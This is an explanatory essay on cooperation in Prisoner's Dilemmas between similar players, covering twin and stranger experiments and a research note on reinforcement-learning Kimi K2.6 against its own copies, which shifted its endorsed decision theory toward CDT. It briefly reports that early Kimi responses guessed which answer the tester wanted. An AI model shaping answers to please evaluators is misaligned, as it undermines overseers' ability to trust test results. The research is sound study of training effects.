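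The first seven replies that Hofstadter describes split five to two in favour of defecting, nearly the same ratio as the final fourteen to six. But a group's overall rate of cooperation can be predictable even if its members match each other no more often than chance. A cooperator in this group met the same move from 5 of the other 19 players, or 26 percent, and a defector from 13 of the 19, or 68 percent. The average of these two rates is 47 percent, slightly below one half because nobody plays against themselves. Any other mixed split among twenty people would give the same average, so a single group can't show whether its members' choices are correlated. To find out, Hofstadter would have had to repeat the test with many groups and see whether some cooperated much more than others.

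### Identical and fraternal twins

Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, gave a Prisoner's Dilemma game to 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged 10 to 82. As they had predicted, the identical twins, who are more closely related, cooperated more often and more consistently. Twins are also more likely to cooperate than strangers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but nothing suggests that they do so because of the symmetry argument. The entry calls the philosophers' imaginary duplicates "replicas" instead of the more usual "twins", partly to distinguish them from the real twins in such experiments.

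We would expect this result from the symmetry argument if identical twins reason more alike than fraternal twins, but we would also expect it from kinship, even if the twins never considered whether their moves would match. Biologists measure relatedness by the share of genes that two relatives have inherited in common, which is 1 for identical twins and about one half for fraternal twins. If each twin valued the other's payoff in proportion to their relatedness, then by the threshold of one half in Osborne's exercise, identical twins would always cooperate and fraternal twins would be indifferent.

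Affection has a similar effect. Segal (2017) writes that losing a twin is somewhat more devastating for identical twins than for fraternal ones, in line with research on how well the twins in each type of pair get along. Segal and Hershberger examined how the twins' moves related to their social closeness and to how similar their IQs were. They also studied how cooperation developed over time. A twin who expects more rounds, or just a journey home together, has an ordinary reason not to provoke the other.

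Identical twins are more closely related than fraternal twins, emotionally closer and probably more alike in their thinking, so comparing the two groups can't show which of these differences affects cooperation. Twins who dislike each other might be more informative. Segal says she occasionally meets both identical and fraternal twins who claim to loathe each other. If such identical twins still cooperated in a single round, affection would not explain it.

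### Strangers who seem similar

Researchers can avoid the problem of kinship by pairing strangers and changing only how similar the strangers believe they are to each other. Ilan Fischer has done this to test his theory of "subjective expected relative similarity". According to the theory, a player treats her perceived similarity to the opponent as the probability that they will make the same move, and cooperates if it is above the matching-rate threshold set by the payoffs. The opponent's estimate may differ from hers, so a player who overestimates the similarity may cooperate with someone who sees none and defects.

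In one experiment, Fischer had 215 undergraduates play games with two different thresholds and led them to see their opponents as either more or less similar to themselves. The table shows how many cooperated.

| Threshold set by the payoffs | Low perceived similarity | High perceived similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 33% | 59% |
| 0.80 | 25% | 34% |

Cooperation rose with similarity and fell when the threshold was higher, as the theory predicts. Similarity added 26 percentage points to cooperation at the lower threshold but only 9 at the higher one. Elsewhere, Fischer found that similarity made more difference at the higher threshold. Raising perceived similarity increased cooperation from 40 to 70 percent there, and from 67 to 80 percent at the lower threshold.

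The theory is consistent with both patterns, because the size of the effect depends on how many people's estimates cross the threshold. Group percentages are therefore a weak test of it. A stricter test would be to ask each player how likely the opponent was to choose as she did, and check whether she switched from defecting to cooperating at the predicted threshold.

Fischer's results are still the best evidence here that people use something like evidential reasoning, since the people he studied respond to both similarity and payoffs. However, people may like those who resemble them, and a player who cares somewhat about her opponent will also respond to the payoffs. An experimenter could test which explanation is right by telling her that the opponent has already cooperated. She should still cooperate if she does so because she likes him, but if she was relying on two unknown moves matching,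 she should now defect and take the larger payoff.

### Two runs of one language model

A language model produces text a small piece at a time. At each step it uses its weights, the numbers it acquired in training, to give every possible next piece a probability, then draws one at random. Two runs with the same weights and prompt therefore start with identical probabilities but usually make different draws. They are much closer to copies than human twins are, since they have no separate memories or upbringing. In the terms used earlier, they are copies that run the same program with separate random numbers.

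Each run has the same probability p of ending in cooperation. A researcher can estimate p by running the prompt many times, which nobody can do with a person. One run's move is evidence about another's only to someone who doesn't already know p. Suppose a model cooperates 95 percent of the time on half of a set of prompts and 5 percent on the other half. For a prompt picked at random, two runs make the same move 90.5 percent of the time, which is high enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate in the standard example. But someone who knows which kind of prompt it is learns nothing more about the second run's move from the first's.

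A model does not have those records during a single run. If its reasoning leads it to cooperate, it can take this as evidence that p is high and that the other run will probably cooperate too.

### Training Kimi K2.6 against itself

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, reports the results of training Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on games of this kind. The researchers used reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to produce responses like those that scored well.

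The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each telling the model that it is playing against another instance with the same weights and the same text. Each player earns 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone cooperator loses 1. A lone defector earns 10 in half of the prompts and 2 in the other half, where every payoff is one point lower than in the standard example.

Many of the prompts are stories about rivals, such as fishing captains on a small lake or ministries setting arms budgets. Others build the game into a small task. In one, the model writes a haiku, and mentioning a river counts as cooperating. In another, it names its favourite animal, and any name starting with A to M counts as cooperating. A model that ignored the scoring and named its usual animal would still be counted as cooperating or defecting, so a move in these games may not reflect any view about copies.

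At each training step, Kimi produced 16 responses to each prompt, for a total of 512 responses. The researchers continued until the training converged, which took 70 steps and about 36,000 responses.

They reproduce three of Kimi's responses to a prompt about two market stall owners who can each hold or slash their prices. At the first training step, Kimi worked out that slashing dominates, then considered Hofstadter's superrationality, and finally held its price because the copy would do the same. Halfway through training, it still held its price. At the last step, it accepted that the copy would reason identically but inferred that both would see that slashing dominates, so it slashed its price. This is the position of those who agree that rational players will choose alike but think they will both defect.

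The first response also contains a guess that puzzles like this are often designed to get the player to cooperate with a copy, so some of Kimi's early cooperation may have come from working out which answer the tester wanted.

### Why the training rewards defection

The researchers graded each response by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15 responses to the same prompt. Training then made responses that scored above their group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

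Take a group with 8 cooperators and 8 defectors, in a game where a lone defector earns 2. Each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors, and each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors. Their averages are

cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1))/15 ≈ −0.07

defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0)/15 ≈ 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so the training makes responses like the defectors' more likely and responses like the cooperators' less likely.

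The same thing happens in any mixed group. With k cooperators among the 16, a cooperator averages (2k − 17)/15 and a defector 2k/15, so the defector is always ahead by 17/15, or about 1.13 points. Yet the group averages k/16, the share of cooperators, which falls from 1 when everyone cooperates to 0 when everyone defects. The training therefore steadily lowers the scores the model earns against itself. Hofstadter's friends were in the same position, since the defectors beat the cooperators but earned less than they would have if everyone had cooperated.

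If all 16 responses make the same move, none of them scores above the average, so the training changes nothing. A model that always cooperated would therefore keep cooperating. But if it cooperated 99 percent of the time, about 15 percent of its groups of 16 would contain at least one defection that the training could reinforce.

All the responses in a group come from the same prompt and the same version of the model, so they share the same p. With p fixed, one response's move is no evidence about another's, and defecting gives a higher payoff. The model in a single run might reasonably treat its own decision as evidence about p, but comparing responses within the group removes this evidence. In effect, the grading scores each move as a causal reasoner would, by how well it does when everyone else's moves stay the same.

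### From moves to opinions

This explains why a model would learn to defect in the training games. It does not explain why the model should change its opinions about decision theory, because the grades depend only on the move. A response that defected by mistake would have received the same grade as one that set out the dominance argument. Researchers would have to test whether the lesson spreads to other questions.

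The researchers asked Kimi an open question about which decision theory is correct and collected 1,000 answers. After the training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to choose CDT as before. When it preferred another theory, it usually chose FDT or a close relative, and rarely EDT itself.

They also used DTBench, a set of test questions that Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published in 2024. One part has 130 questions about attitudes, and a model's answer to each can agree with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither. After the training, 24 of Kimi's answers moved from EDT only to CDT only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to CDT only. On balance, Kimi switched on about 32 percent of the questions where its answer had agreed with EDT only.

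So the training also affected Kimi's answers to abstract questions unrelated to haikus or market stalls, though most of its answers in favour of EDT remained. The experiment does not isolate the cause of the shift. Rewarding a model for defecting against strangers might also make it more likely to accept dominance arguments. A second training run with strangers in place of copies would show how much the copies mattered.

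Kimi's answers after the training also depended on how the researchers worded the question. Before the training, it never agreed that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin is irrational. Afterwards, it agreed 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, an internet forum where cooperating is the popular view, recommends irrational behaviour in the same game, Kimi answered no all 20 times, both before and after the training. A person who believed that cooperating was irrational would have to answer yes to both questions. Kimi's reasoning on the LessWrong question usually ended by agreeing with the forum that cooperation is rational. The training seems to have made certain arguments come up more often, rather than giving Kimi a settled belief.

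For comparison, the researchers asked models from two other companies the open question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100, although Fable often added that it favoured the wider family of theories associated with LessWrong. Both models were endorsing a theory, and neither had to make a move against its copy. A model could endorse FDT in a discussion and still defect when a prompt describes two rival fishing boats, just as Buresh could assume that everyone thought as he did and defect anyway.

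### Whether ordinary training would do the same

The researchers claim only to have shown that the effect is possible. They chose a very simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model it meant to release on games so close to a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. Training in which several models interact in more general ways might be far more common and have a similar effect. But its pressure towards CDT could be much weaker and less consistent, and later training might easily reverse it. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in practice.

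They also suggest defences, such as telling the model to use causal reasoning during the games, so that it might connect the habit with the instruction and drop the habit when the instruction is gone. They warn that this could backfire by producing more of the behaviour, which the training would then strengthen.

Another defence is to have the model choose the policy that it would selfishly want every copy in its position to follow. The researchers say this would be enough to defeat their own training, because the model would always cooperate and leave no defections to reward. They are right about the 16 prompts in which a lone defector earns 2. In the other 16, a lone defector earns 10, and copies that cooperate with probability p can each expect 9p − 8p² points. This peaks at about 2.5 points when p is about 0.56, compared with 1 point if they always cooperate. A model that applied this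 rule correctly would therefore defect in nearly half of its responses to those prompts, and the training would reinforce each defection.

The researchers discuss this difficulty for a game in which a lone defector earns 4 and the best probability is 75 percent. They propose giving the model an outside source of random numbers, so that it can randomise without learning to do it internally. But a response that follows a draw of "cooperate" would still score less than one that defects. Training might therefore teach the model to ignore the draws, like a player in the Platonia dilemma who rolls the die, loses, and sends the telegram anyway.
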